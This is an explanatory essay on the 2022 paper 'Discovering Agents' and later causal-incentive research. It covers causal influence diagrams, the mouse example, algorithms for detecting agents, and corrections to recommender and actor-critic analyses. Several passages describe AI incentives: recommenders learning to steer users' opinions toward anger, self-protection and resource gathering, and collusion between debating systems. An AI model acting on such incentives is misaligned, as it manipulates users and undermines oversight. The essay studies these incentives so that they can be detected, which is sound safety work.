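# "Discovering Agents" (2022) and the causal incentives research that followed

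## Causal diagrams of agents and the problem the paper addressed

*Discovering Agents* (2022), by Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, defines agents in terms of cause and effect and sets out a procedure for finding them by experiment. An agent, loosely, is something that acts to bring about an outcome, such as a person, an animal or a firm. It is less clear whether thermostats and trained neural networks qualify. Four of the six authors worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and their interest in identifying agents came from AI safety, where it matters whether a system has a goal and what that goal is. A system that competently pursues a goal may keep pursuing it in circumstances its designers didn't foresee. It may also gather resources or protect itself, because those things help with almost any goal.

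*Discovering Agents* grew out of existing research that used causal models to study incentives. According to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, its researcher Ryan Carey and DeepMind's Tom Everitt, the paper's last-named author, founded a working group on this subject in late 2020. The group, now called the Causal Incentives Working Group, wants to understand agents and their incentives in order to design safe and fair algorithms. It works from the idea that a system's incentives depend on the causal relationships between its objective and the things it can influence. If so, a diagram of those relationships might reveal an unwelcome incentive before anyone trains the system.

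People had traditionally used influence diagrams to improve their own decisions. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues instead used them to predict what a machine learning system would do once trained to optimise an objective.

### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues explain their method using the example of a mouse in a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle square and chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so its new position (X) matches its choice with probability 0.75, and otherwise it slides the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it does not.

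A structural causal model (SCM), a format developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, describes such a world with a set of variables, an equation for each variable, and a probability distribution over noise terms. The noise terms stand for whatever the model leaves out, and once their values are fixed, the equations determine everything else. Here one noise term determines whether the mouse slips. The equation for X, the mouse's position, returns the mouse's choice D if it does not slip and the opposite square if it does. Another noise term determines where the cheese is, and the equation for U returns 1 when X matches that location. Drawing an arrow from each variable to the ones whose equations use it gives the causal graph D → X → U.

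We can use the equations to work out the effects of an intervention, which replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. A hard intervention sets a variable to a constant. For example, if someone lifts the mouse and puts it down on the right, the equation for X is replaced by the constant "right", which changes the mouse's chance of getting cheese but not its earlier choice. A soft intervention replaces the equation with a different rule that may still depend on the same inputs. If someone spreads grit on the ice, X still follows D, but more reliably.

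A causal influence diagram (CID) is a causal graph with three kinds of node. Decision nodes, drawn as squares, stand for the agent's choices. Utility nodes, drawn as diamonds, stand for the agent's objectives, and chance nodes stand for all other variables. An arrow into a decision means that the agent knows the value of that variable when it chooses. The mouse's D has no incoming arrow, so the mouse chooses without seeing the cheese. A decision node has no equation until the agent supplies one, called its policy. Everitt and colleagues treat the agent's task as choosing the policy with the highest expected utility. With the policy filled in, the diagram becomes an ordinary SCM again.

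### Reading an incentive off the graph

The most useful idea for what follows is the instrumental control incentive, which is an agent's reason to influence a variable because doing so raises its utility. The exact definition compares the mouse's ordinary expected utility with its expected utility if its position were what it would be under some choice d, while everything else stayed as its actual policy made it. The mouse has an instrumental control incentive on its position if, under every optimal policy, the two differ for some d. This means that the agent's influence on the variable, taken by itself, affects how well the agent does.

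Everitt and colleagues proved that a graph with a single decision admits such an incentive exactly when the variable lies on a directed path from the decision to a utility node. The mouse's position meets this condition because it lies on the path D → X → U. If the mouse also leaves paw prints in the frost, its decision affects them, but they are only a side effect because no arrow leads from the prints to the cheese. If the cheese's location had its own node, the mouse would benefit from controlling it (a separate concept, value of control), but could not do so because no path runs from its decision to the location.

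A graph that "admits" an incentive shows only that the incentive is possible. If the path is missing, no set of equations that fits the graph can produce the incentive. But the path can be present without the incentive. For example, if the ice were so slick that the mouse ended up left or right with even odds whatever it chose, the path would remain but the incentive would disappear. The graph also doesn't show how strong an incentive is.

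Everitt and colleagues had more practical cases than mice in mind, such as a system that picks posts for a user and earns utility from clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions and the opinions affect the clicks, so the opinions are on a path from decision to utility. The system may therefore have an incentive to change them. For instance, if emotional users are easier to predict, it might choose posts that stir up strong emotions. An analyst can see this without knowing how the system works internally, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

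### Who drew the squares?

All of this requires a correct diagram. Designers often know the arrows, because they built the system and chose its objective. They are less likely to know which nodes should be squares (decisions) or diamonds (utilities). In *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues listed "a clearer semantics for decision and utility nodes" among their unresolved problems. Kenton and colleagues say more bluntly that modellers often just assume the causal model without much justification. In *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, their summary for a general audience, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) ask how anyone knows that a CID accurately models a training set-up.

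The arrows alone don't show which variables are decisions or utilities. For example, a marble might drop from a chute, bounce to the wrong side a quarter of the time, and sometimes ring a bell. Its causal graph is the same chain of three nodes as the mouse's, and with suitable numbers its SCM exactly matches that of a mouse with a settled policy. Nobody would call the marble a decision-maker, but an analyst could still mark its first node as a decision with a square and the bell as a utility with a diamond without contradicting the SCM.

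A wrong label can also lead an analyst to miss an incentive. Suppose the analyst decides that the mouse likes the right-hand square, marks X as the utility and drops the cheese from the diagram. The path now ends at X, and the diagram shows no reason for the mouse to care about food. The same problem has occurred with real designs. One reasonable-looking diagram of a common set-up in reinforcement learning (training by reward) treated one of the system's two decision-making parts as an ordinary variable. The path test then implied that the system was not trying to influence its own reward, although in any practical sense it was.

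### Mechanism variables

The mouse and the marble differ in how they would respond if their surroundings changed. If the cheese were on the left nine times out of ten and the mouse learned this, it would start going left. The marble would drop as before even if the bell were moved.

To represent this, Kenton and colleagues give each original variable exactly one mechanism variable, which stands for the rule that produces the original. The original variables, called object-level variables, describe what happens in one run, such as the mouse's position. The mechanism of X is the iciness of the floor (0.75), the mechanism of U is the distribution of the cheese (0.9), and the mechanism of D is the mouse's policy. A mechanised causal graph shows both kinds of variable and allows arrows between mechanisms. In the mouse's graph, arrows run from the iciness and the cheese distribution to the policy,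 because a change in either can change what the mouse does. The marble's graph has no arrows between mechanisms.

Those arrows depart from common practice, because causal modellers usually assume that mechanisms are independent of one another. For example, the law that makes air colder at altitude is the same in a flat country and a mountainous one. The statistician Philip Dawid had drawn similar rule-like nodes in 2002 and acknowledged that there might be links between them, but did not explore them. Kenton and colleagues adapted their version from work by Lewis Hammond and colleagues on causality in games, and added the idea of using the links as evidence of an agent. They also let the mechanism arrows, unlike the object-level arrows, form loops, because two agents may each choose a policy based on the other's.

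Whether the mouse can find out about the grit depends on when the experimenter spreads it. Suppose the experimenter puts the mouse on the ice repeatedly, and the mouse can learn only from earlier runs. If the experimenter grits the floor for every run, the mouse can adapt. This changes a mechanism, and it happens before the agent settles on a policy. If the experimenter instead waits until the mouse has formed a habit and then grits the floor once, without warning, the mouse carries on as usual, even if the habit no longer makes sense. This changes only the object level, after the policy is set, so it shows the effects of the mouse's existing policy but not whether the mouse would have chosen another. Only changes to mechanisms can therefore distinguish an agent from a marble.

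### The definition, a firm and a rock

"Discovering Agents" defines an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. Kenton and colleagues describe this as the first formal causal definition of agents. The formal version consists of tests on the arrows between mechanisms.

A firm that sets a price to maximise its profit passes this test. If its customers became more sensitive to price and the firm learned of it, the firm would probably change the price, because it chose that price for its effect on profit. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails. It stops the water effectively, but in a wider pipe the rock would be the same and the water would flow past it.

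The thermostat is a harder case. If the heater were rewired to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold, so by the definition it is not an agent. However, its designers would have built a different thermostat had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to most reinforcement learning, where they count the training process as an agent but generally not the finished policy once it is frozen. They grant that this may seem inconvenient, but regard it as an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. Whether a system counts as an agent therefore depends on where the analyst draws its boundary.

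The choice of variables matters too. Leave the cheese out of the model, and the mouse's position will come out as its goal.

### Older accounts of agency

Economics and game theory treat an agent as something that selects a policy to optimise an objective. The causal definition is consistent with this view but drops the textbook assumption that the agents and their objectives are known in advance. Its relation to the philosophical and computational accounts is less straightforward.

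The best-known account of agency is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) explains that to take the intentional stance towards a thing is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and desire, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and extensively this way really is a believer. He considered the objection that even a lectern might qualify, since one could describe it as wanting to stay at the centre of the civilised world and therefore not moving. He replied that this description adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew the lectern would stay put. The causal definition instead excludes the lectern, like the rock, because it would stay put no matter what staying put achieved. Kenton and colleagues allow that their definition may be either an alternative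 to the intentional stance or an elaboration of it. It seems closer to an elaboration, because Dennett also observes that richer systems, unlike simple thermostats, respond appropriately when someone puts them in a changed environment.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had already tried to make Dennett's idea computable. They describe a system's behaviour in two ways, as that of a device that maps inputs directly to outputs and as that of an agent that optimises a goal. They give each description a prior probability of one half, then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the system is an agent. A falling stone is classified as a device, because a goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain its parabolic path, while a thermostat is a borderline case.

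Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to this method. In a world as small as the mouse's, the whole policy is "go right", and mentioning a goal could not make that shorter. The method also looks only at what a system does, so it may mistake the rock for an agent. Both objections seem right, though the older method has the advantage of needing only observations, while the newer one needs experiments. The two methods also disagree about a much more important case than the rock, the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo. Orseau and colleagues offer it as a system that strongly invites description as an agent, because "it wants to win" is far shorter than a huge list of weights. But once frozen, a network of that kind will not adapt if somebody changes the rules of Go, so by the causal definition it would not normally be an agent.

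In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) defines an optimising system in physical terms, as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations towards a small set of target configurations, and keeps doing so when disturbed. Examples include a team building a house and a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley. Kenton and colleagues object that this definition leaves open which part of the system is the agent and which part is its environment. Flint also asks whether a tiny change could direct the system towards a new target, but Kenton and colleagues do not see how that would identify the decisions in a causal graph, since intervening on almost any node changes the outcome. These objections are fair up to a point, but Flint set out to do without the division between agent and environment, and counts a tree as an optimising system in which it makes no sense to ask which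 part does the optimising.

The closest match is Scott Garrabrant's short definition in MIRI's *Saving Time* (2021), that agency is time travel. An agent models the consequences of its actions and chooses on that basis, so in a sense the later consequence causes the earlier action. The mouse's graph has this shape. Its object-level arrows run forward from choice to position to cheese, while its mechanism arrows run back from the ice and the cheese to the policy. No physical effect precedes its cause, because the policy depends on the general rule about where cheese tends to be, which the mouse can learn beforehand, and not on the outcome of the current run. Garrabrant also tried to explain the apparent backward causation through an abstract model of the consequences that comes before the choice, but he doubted that Pearl's framework could yet handle variables that are abstract versions of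 other variables. Kenton and colleagues stay within that framework and give the rules their own nodes.

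## How the algorithms find decisions, goals and agents

*Discovering Agents* contains three algorithms. Algorithm 1 uses the results of experiments to draw a mechanised causal graph. Algorithm 2 turns that graph into a game graph, which is a CID that can include several agents. Algorithm 3 converts a game graph back into a mechanised causal graph.

### From experiments to arrows

The input to Algorithm 1 is the probability of every outcome under every combination of interventions. The mouse example has six variables: the mouse's choice D, its position X, the cheese outcome U, and the mechanism for each (the policy, the iciness and the cheese distribution). A single run doesn't reveal the policy, since a mouse that steps right once could always go right or could be choosing at random. Kenton and colleagues would let the mouse repeat the task until it stops learning, then observe many more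 runs.

For each ordered pair of variables, W and V, the experimenter fixes all the other variables, changes W, and checks whether the probabilities for V change. If they change under at least one setting of the other variables, the algorithm draws an arrow from W to V. This "leave-one-out" procedure finds the right graph almost by definition, because an arrow from W to V means that V depends on W when the other variables are fixed. It works even if the graph has loops.

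Let p be the probability that the mouse ends up where it meant to go, and q the probability that the cheese is on the right. If the mouse sets off to the right, it gets the cheese either by not slipping when the cheese is on the right or by slipping when the cheese is on the left. Its probability of getting the cheese is therefore pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). With p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, that is 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70, compared with 0.30 if it sets off to the left.

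| p (keeps its footing) | q (cheese on the right) | Chance of cheese going right | Chance of cheese going left | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.5 | any | 0.50 | 0.50 | tie |
| any | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | tie |

Changing only q to 0.1, or only p to 0.25, reverses the mouse's policy, so Algorithm 1 draws arrows to the policy from both the cheese distribution and the iciness. The fourth row of the table shows why the experimenter has to hold everything else fixed. If both numbers change at once, the mouse still goes right, which could wrongly suggest that neither matters. The policy can also stay the same when a change is too small. If q drops only to 0.6, going right still succeeds 55% of the time, so the mouse still goes right. The algorithm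 therefore has to try every pair of values before it can rule out an arrow.

An appendix to "Discovering Agents" shows how one rule can cause another. Suppose a program plays two rounds, each time picking a slot machine and receiving a payout. Its second policy depends on the first payout, which depended on the payout rule. If we leave the first round's events out of the graph, an arrow runs directly from the payout rule to the second policy. If we then combine the two rounds' versions of each rule, we get an ordinary mechanised graph with an arrow from the payout mechanism to the policy.

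### What the experiments cost

Six variables make 30 ordered pairs. Even if each variable had only two values, the other four could take 16 settings for each pair, which makes 480 comparisons. Many of these share data because each experiment sets five variables and measures the sixth, so 192 experiments would cover all 480.

In a forum discussion of "Discovering Agents", Kenton estimated that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs of variables does grow that way, but the number of settings of the other variables for each pair doubles with every two-valued variable added. A model with ten object-level variables and their ten mechanisms has 380 pairs and up to 262,144 settings for each.

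Other methods need far fewer experiments if the modeller can assume more. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, proved that about log₂(N) + 1 experiments are enough for N variables when the experimenter can randomise many of them at once. For eight variables that means four experiments, compared with seven if the experimenter randomises one variable at a time. Each experiment is a whole randomised study, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 192 above. The result also assumes no hidden common causes and no feedback loops. Kenton and colleagues suggest using such a method for the object-level arrows, which never form loops. The arrows between mechanisms can form loops, so they would need a different method.

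Kenton and colleagues leave open whether agents can be found without experiments. Compagno and Zennaro (2026), in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, show that they can in some simple cases. In one example, the weather and a heater both affect the temperature of a room, but neither affects the other. If the records nevertheless show the heater on whenever the weather is cold, somebody is probably watching the temperature and operating the heater. The inference depends on starting with the right causal graph, and the absence of such a pattern doesn't rule out an agent. It seems a thermostat would leave the same pattern, so the method detects something broader than agents as *Discovering Agents* defines them.

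### Separating goals from means

The mouse wants the cheese and has no interest in the ice for its own sake, but so far the two arrows into its policy look the same. The second half of Algorithm 1 distinguishes the arrows by labelling some as terminal edges.

The experimenter needs to cut a variable off from its effects, and does so with a structural mechanism intervention on each of the variable's children. Kenton and colleagues define such an intervention on a variable V as a change to V's mechanism that stops V from depending on its object-level parents, so that P(V | parents of V) = P(V). Because these interventions change mechanisms, an agent can learn about them and adapt.

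An arrow from W's mechanism to V's mechanism is terminal if it passes two tests:

1. V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism under some intervention that cuts W off from its effects. This indicates that W matters for its own sake.
2. V's mechanism stops responding to W's mechanism under every intervention that cuts V off from its effects. This indicates that V adapts because of what it brings about.

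The arrow from the cheese distribution to the policy passes both tests. It passes the first because U has no effects in the graph, so there is nothing to cut and the policy still responds to the cheese distribution. For the second, the experimenter can set p to 0.5, which makes the mouse's position independent of its choice. The mouse then gets the cheese half the time whichever direction it chooses, so moving the cheese no longer changes its policy.

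The arrow from the iciness fails the first test. The experimenter cuts X off from U by setting q to 0.5, so that the mouse's position no longer affects its chance of finding cheese. Changing p from 0.75 to 0.25 then leaves the mouse's policy unchanged, since the mouse had adapted to the ice only because its position affected whether it ate.

### From arrows to agents

Algorithm 2 uses only the terminal edges. If a terminal edge runs from W's mechanism to V's mechanism, the algorithm marks V as a decision and W as a utility. It marks every other variable as a chance node. It then assigns decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal edges connect their mechanisms, directly or through a chain.

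The mouse's graph has one terminal edge, so D is a decision, U is a utility and X is a chance node, and there is one agent. If the mouse needed two moves to reach the cheese, terminal edges would run from the cheese distribution to the policies for both moves, and both moves would belong to the same agent. With two mice in separate boxes, the terminal edges would be unconnected, so the mice would count as two agents. The marble's graph has no edges between mechanisms, so the algorithm returns the causal graph unchanged.

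The labels depend on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues give an example in which a blueprint determines how a manufacturer builds a thermometer, and the thermometer determines whether the readings are correct. With all three variables in the graph, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, because a different temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer. If the modeller leaves out correctness instead, the thermometer becomes the utility. Kenton and colleagues consider each labelling reasonable for the variables chosen, although few people would ordinarily call a thermometer a decision.

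### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Algorithm 2 can find a decision under fairly modest conditions. The graph has to include the utility or something on the way to it, and the outcome has to matter enough to shape the agent's behaviour. The experimenter also has to be able to make changes that alter the best policy and that the agent can respond to. Under these conditions alone, however, the algorithm may also report decisions that don't exist. Theorem 1 says that Algorithm 1 followed by Algorithm 2 returns exactly the true game graph if five stronger assumptions hold:

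1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, with causal paths running from its decisions to its own utilities, and no two agents share a utility.
2. Every agent plays a best response, which is a policy with the highest expected utility given what the others do. It does so in every situation that could arise and after any change to the mechanisms.
3. Agents break ties in a fixed order, so they never switch between equally good policies for no reason.
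4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges.
5. The experimenter can make any variable follow any deterministic function of its parents.

The proof shows why the agents must play best responses. For any decision and a path from it to one of the agent's utilities, the experimenter changes how each variable on the path depends on the one before it, so that one option gives a utility of 1 and the other gives 0. In the mouse's case, this means a floor with perfect grip and cheese that is always on the right. A best-responding agent chooses the option with a utility of 1. The experimenter then reverses the last link, which swaps the two utilities, and the agent switches to the other option. This switch reveals the terminal edge. A mouse that went right out of habit would not switch, and the algorithm would miss its decision.

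Best responses also prevent the algorithm from finding goals that aren't there. Suppose a mouse is so used to heading for the right-hand square that it still compensates for the ice when the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. Its policy would respond to the iciness even with its position, X, cut off from its utility, U, so the algorithm would wrongly label X as a utility. An optimiser would ignore the ice, because nothing it could do would change its expected utility.

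Playing a best response isn't enough to make something an agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) points out that any variable can count as best-responding if we assign it a constant utility, since every policy is then equally good. The marble would also qualify this way, but Algorithm 2 excludes it by requiring the policy to change when circumstances do.

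Theorem 1 guarantees that the algorithms will tell perfect optimisers from ordinary mechanisms in worlds made up of only these two, which is a narrower result than the paper's title might suggest. The second assumption requires agents to choose optimally even in environments that the experimenter has changed arbitrarily, which is far more than we could expect of a real mouse or a trained neural network. The algorithms might still give useful answers about imperfect agents, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) is more careful than the 2022 abstract, adding that the method works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

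The fourth assumption is a weak form of the usual view that mechanisms don't affect one another. Many machine learning methods rely on the full version, the independent causal mechanisms principle, which adds that knowing one mechanism gives no information about the others. The mouse violates both parts, because its policy changes when the cheese moves, and anyone who sees the policy reverse learns something about the cheese or the ice. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the principle fails for any agent's decision rule and for any mechanism relevant to that rule. This limits the principle's use with data that agents help to generate, such as sociological data or data from a reinforcement learning system during training. They hope Algorithm 1 could identify the arrows that violate the principle, so researchers could apply the principle only where it holds.

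### From a game graph back to mechanisms

Algorithm 3 starts from a game graph and works out, without experiments, which arrows between mechanisms must exist if the agents play best responses. First it gives every variable a mechanism. Then, for each decision, it determines which other mechanisms the agent would need to know about to choose well.

The algorithm uses a test called s-reachability to determine which variables' mechanisms are relevant to a decision's policy. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch devised the test in 2003 for relationships between decisions, and Kenton and colleagues apply it to all variables. To test a variable V, we add an imaginary extra parent to it, then suppose we know the decision and everything the agent observed when making it. If knowing the extra parent's value could still help us predict the agent's utilities downstream of the decision, V's mechanism is relevant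 and gets an arrow to the policy. The arrow is terminal if V is one of the agent's utilities and a path leads from the decision to V without passing through another of them.

Both the iciness and the cheese distribution pass this test in the original example. But suppose the cheese's location has its own node and the mouse can see the location before choosing. On a floor with reasonable grip, the best policy is then to head for the cheese, regardless of how often it is on the right. The extra parent adds no information once we know where the cheese is, so no arrow runs from the mechanism for its location to the policy.

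The arrows also depend on what kind of rationality we assume. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) extends Koller and Milch's idea of relevance to decision-making principles other than best response, and different mechanisms could be relevant under those principles.

Applying Algorithm 3 and then Algorithm 2 to a game graph that satisfies the five assumptions returns the original game graph (Theorem 2). Theorem 3 covers the reverse, from a mechanised graph to a game graph and back, but it needs an extra condition. Any mechanism with an incoming arrow from another mechanism must also have an incoming terminal edge, which in practice means that only decisions have mechanisms that respond to others. Suppose ice from the floor spreads to the cheese dispenser and jams it, so that an icier floor means more cheese on the left. The mechanised graph would have an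 arrow from the iciness to the cheese distribution. The game graph cannot represent this arrow, so Algorithm 3 could not restore it.

### Shared goals and indirect influence

Kenton and colleagues describe two cases that violate the first assumption and make Algorithm 2 give the wrong answer. They believe Algorithm 1 still produces the correct mechanised graph in both cases.

The assistance game models a robot helping a human. The human knows their own preferences, but the robot can learn about them only by watching the human. Each acts twice and both have the same utility, so terminal edges run from that utility's mechanism to all four policies. Algorithm 2 puts everything that terminal edges connect into one agent, so it merges the human and the robot.

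Treating two partners with the same goal as one agent can lead to false predictions, as an example from Jørgensen and colleagues shows. Two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each receives 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing otherwise. If both are choosing 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so two best-responding agents can keep choosing 0 indefinitely. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a future version of Algorithm 2 might separate such partners by looking for loops between their policies, since loops can arise when each policy depends on the other.

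In the other case, an agent can affect its own utility only by changing what another agent does. Suppose a farmer wants to keep the mouse away from some grain in the right-hand square, and decides where to put the cheese. The mouse can't see the cheese when it chooses where to go, but it has learned from earlier runs where the farmer tends to put it. In any single run, the farmer's choice affects whether the mouse eats the cheese but not whether the grain is safe. But over many runs, the farmer can draw the mouse to the left by regularly putting cheese there.

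Algorithm 2 labels both the farmer's choice and the safety of the grain as chance nodes. Its leave-one-out procedure holds the mouse's policy fixed while testing whether the farmer responds to changes in what happens to the grain. Under that restriction, nothing the farmer does can protect the grain, so a best-responding farmer has no reason to adapt. This is a significant gap, because people often try to achieve their goals by changing how others behave, as a government does when it sets a fine.

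Jørgensen and colleagues' definition of first mover rationality fits the farmer. A first mover chooses its policy on the assumption that the other agents will then play their best responses to it. To apply the definition, we have to specify which other variables the first mover believes are agents and what it believes their utilities are.

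## Corrected models, objections and replies

Kenton and colleagues tried their method on diagrams that researchers had already drawn, including some of their own. In two cases, the path test for instrumental control incentives had wrongly indicated that a learning system had no such incentive.

### A recommender that predicts clicks

A system that earns utility from clicks may have an incentive to change its users' opinions. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues proposed giving the system a model of the user's original opinions and setting its utility to the number of clicks predicted with that model, instead of the number the user makes. The system's posts may still change the user's opinions, but no arrow leads from the changed opinions to the utility. By the path test, the system has no incentive to change them, so Everitt and colleagues judged the design safe.

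Kenton and colleagues ask where the predictions come from. Engineers often fit such a model to records of past users. Suppose the records show that angry posts made people angrier and that angry people clicked more. The fitted model will predict many clicks for angry posts, and the recommender will choose them. If people stopped reacting this way and the engineers refitted the model, its predictions would change, and so would the recommender's choices.

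In the mechanised graph, this means an arrow from the mechanism for the changed opinions to the mechanism for the utility, and a terminal edge from there to the policy. The recommender adapts to how its posts change people, which Kenton and colleagues interpret as influencing them in a goal-directed way. Everitt and colleagues probably had a different procedure in mind, in which the predictions don't depend on how people react. The extra arrow would then be missing and the verdict could still be correct, but the original diagram is the same for both procedures.

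The path test still correctly shows that, within a single run, the predicted clicks don't depend on what happens to the user's opinions, so the recommender has no instrumental control incentive on them in the strict sense. The mistake was to infer that the recommender wouldn't learn to change those opinions. Kenton and colleagues write that the example casts doubt on the reliability of graphical incentive analysis in general, and they list six papers that had applied it. They advise trusting the analysis only when no mechanism other than a policy has incoming arrows. To check that, an analyst has to know how the designers built the utility as well as what it depends on.

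### An actor and its critic

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had privately questioned incentive analysis in 2019, using the example of actor-critic learning. In this common form of reinforcement learning, one component (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how good they are. In the one-step version, the critic produces Q, its estimate of the reward for each action. The actor chooses an action A, which affects the state of the world S, and S affects the reward R. The actor's utility is Y = Q(A), the critic's estimate for the chosen action. The critic's utility is W = −(R − Y)², which is highest when its estimate matches the reward.

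Engineers train actor-critic systems to obtain reward, and the systems obtain it by changing the state. But the path test finds no incentive to influence the state or the reward in a seemingly reasonable model that treats the critic as the only agent and the actor as an ordinary variable. In that model, the critic's decision reaches its utility along the path Q → Y → W, while the state and the reward lie on a different route, which starts at A.

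Algorithms 1 and 2 find two agents instead, because the policies of both the actor and the critic have incoming terminal edges. The critic's policy responds to changes in how actions affect the state, since these alter the reward it has to predict. The actor's utility depends only on the scores, so these changes affect its policy only by changing the scores, and have no effect on it if the critic's policy is held fixed.

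This corrects the diagram but doesn't recover the missing incentive, because the path test works only for graphs with one agent. Kenton and colleagues say researchers would need a new concept for the influence the actor and critic exert jointly. They also offer a coarser graph, A → S → R, in which a single agent chooses A and has utility R. In this graph, the path test finds incentives to influence the state and the reward. They say this graph accurately describes the same system, but give no proof.

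### Proving that two agents make one

Jørgensen and colleagues supplied the proof in 2026. They used causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully summarises a detailed one. The analyst specifies how to translate values and interventions from the detailed model into the simple one. The simple model is a valid abstraction if intervening in the detailed model and then translating the outcome gives the same probabilities as translating the intervention and then making it in the simple model. In a strong abstraction, every intervention in the simple model also corresponds to at least one in the detailed model.

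Suppose the actor has two actions. The first leads to a good state with probability 0.3 and the second with probability 0.8. The good state gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the bad state with probability 0.2. An accurate critic scores the first action at 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41 and the second at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, so the actor picks the second, as would a single agent maximising reward. If an experimenter swaps the two reward probabilities, the scores become 0.69 and 0.34, and both the actor and the single agent switch to the first action. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the two models agree for any such probabilities, so the one-agent graph is a strong abstraction of the two-agent one.

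The proof depends on a critic that scores every action accurately, including those the actor never takes. However, W penalises the critic only for its score of the action taken. With the original numbers, a critic that scored the second action at 0 would receive no penalty while the actor kept choosing the first, and the actor would keep choosing the first because its score of 0.41 is higher. Each would be playing a best response to the other, but the actor would never take the better action. Jørgensen and colleagues avoid this case by specifying an accurate critic. The equivalence also doesn't cover interventions on the critic. If someone tampered with the critic's scores, the actor would follow them, and a model without a critic couldn't predict the result.

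They also prove, in the other direction, that if none of the low-level rules behind a high-level variable respond to changes in other rules, that variable can't be an agent in any interesting sense at the higher level. The result requires a strong abstraction that keeps all values of the variable's inputs distinct, since lumping inputs together can make a fixed rule look adaptive. One possible use is in AI safety schemes where two systems debate each other and safety depends on their not colluding. So far, the result covers only the simplest way of ruling out a collective agent.

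For a case with many members, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and each citizen gains from their own country's pollution but suffers from the world total. They changed how much the citizens favored pollution, as a tax might, and trained a neural network to translate those changes into the preferences of five imaginary agents, each representing a whole country. They then measured how well this five-agent model predicted pollution, compared with always predicting the level from before the change.

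The error fell by 95.0% under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which uses payments to make honest voting worthwhile and then picks the level with the greatest total benefit to citizens. That figure mostly checks the fitting method, because the equations guarantee that such a country behaves exactly like one agent. Median voting is more informative because it offers no such guarantee, and the error still fell by 88.6%. When each country followed a randomly chosen citizen, the model did 9.3% worse than the baseline, because nobody knows in advance who will be chosen. This doesn't quite show that a dictatorship lacks agency, since a country that followed one known citizen would act just like an agent with that citizen's preferences. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept, not a realistic model of countries.

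### Frozen policies and language models

Under the causal definition, a thermostat or a frozen policy is an agent only together with whatever designed or trained it. In a critique on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, Roman Leventov said he expected this to confuse readers who think of agents as physical things. He preferred the term "consequentialist" because he thought "agent" already had too many meanings.

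Another critic on the forum asked about trained networks that respond to what they observe, and gave three cases. The first network was trained to find cheese that was always on the left, and it keeps going left after someone moves the cheese. The critic agreed that this is not an agent. The second network was also trained with the cheese always on the left, but it can see the cheese and heads for it wherever it is. The third is a language model with fixed weights, acting in a simulated world. When someone weakens gravity, the model detects the change, reasons about it in its context (the text it is working from) and moves differently. The critic thought the second and third systems should count as agents, though nobody had retrained them.

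These two cases seem different. The second network follows the same rule, "go towards the cheese", before and after the cheese moves. If someone reversed its controls, it would keep walking away from the cheese, and it fails the test for the same reason as the thermostat. A capable language model would probably switch to a new rule after a few steps with reversed controls, so its policy can change even though its weights are frozen. The critic suggested treating in-context learning as the mechanism that produces the policy, and this seems right. It's also compatible with the paper, which says only that a trained policy "in general" won't be an agent.

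In the comments on the forum post by Kenton and colleagues, Ryan Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Everitt replied that the reflex would be different had humans evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution, much as the thermostat reflects one by its designers. Everitt contrasted such cases with "proper agents", which are agents in themselves. Humans qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, while an ant probably doesn't quite. Everitt called these thoughts half-developed and was not discussing language models, but a model that adapts in context would seem to be a proper agent with respect to whatever changes it can detect and respond to.

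A related complaint is that the method leaves out learning. It assumes that once an experimenter changes a mechanism, every agent moves straight to its new best policy. Leventov pointed out that people can change a policy after a single event, and that others anticipate this, so some arrows should run from events to mechanisms. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own models, which describe policies that have settled. Systems that learn alongside one another may cycle through policies without settling.

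### Who chooses the variables?

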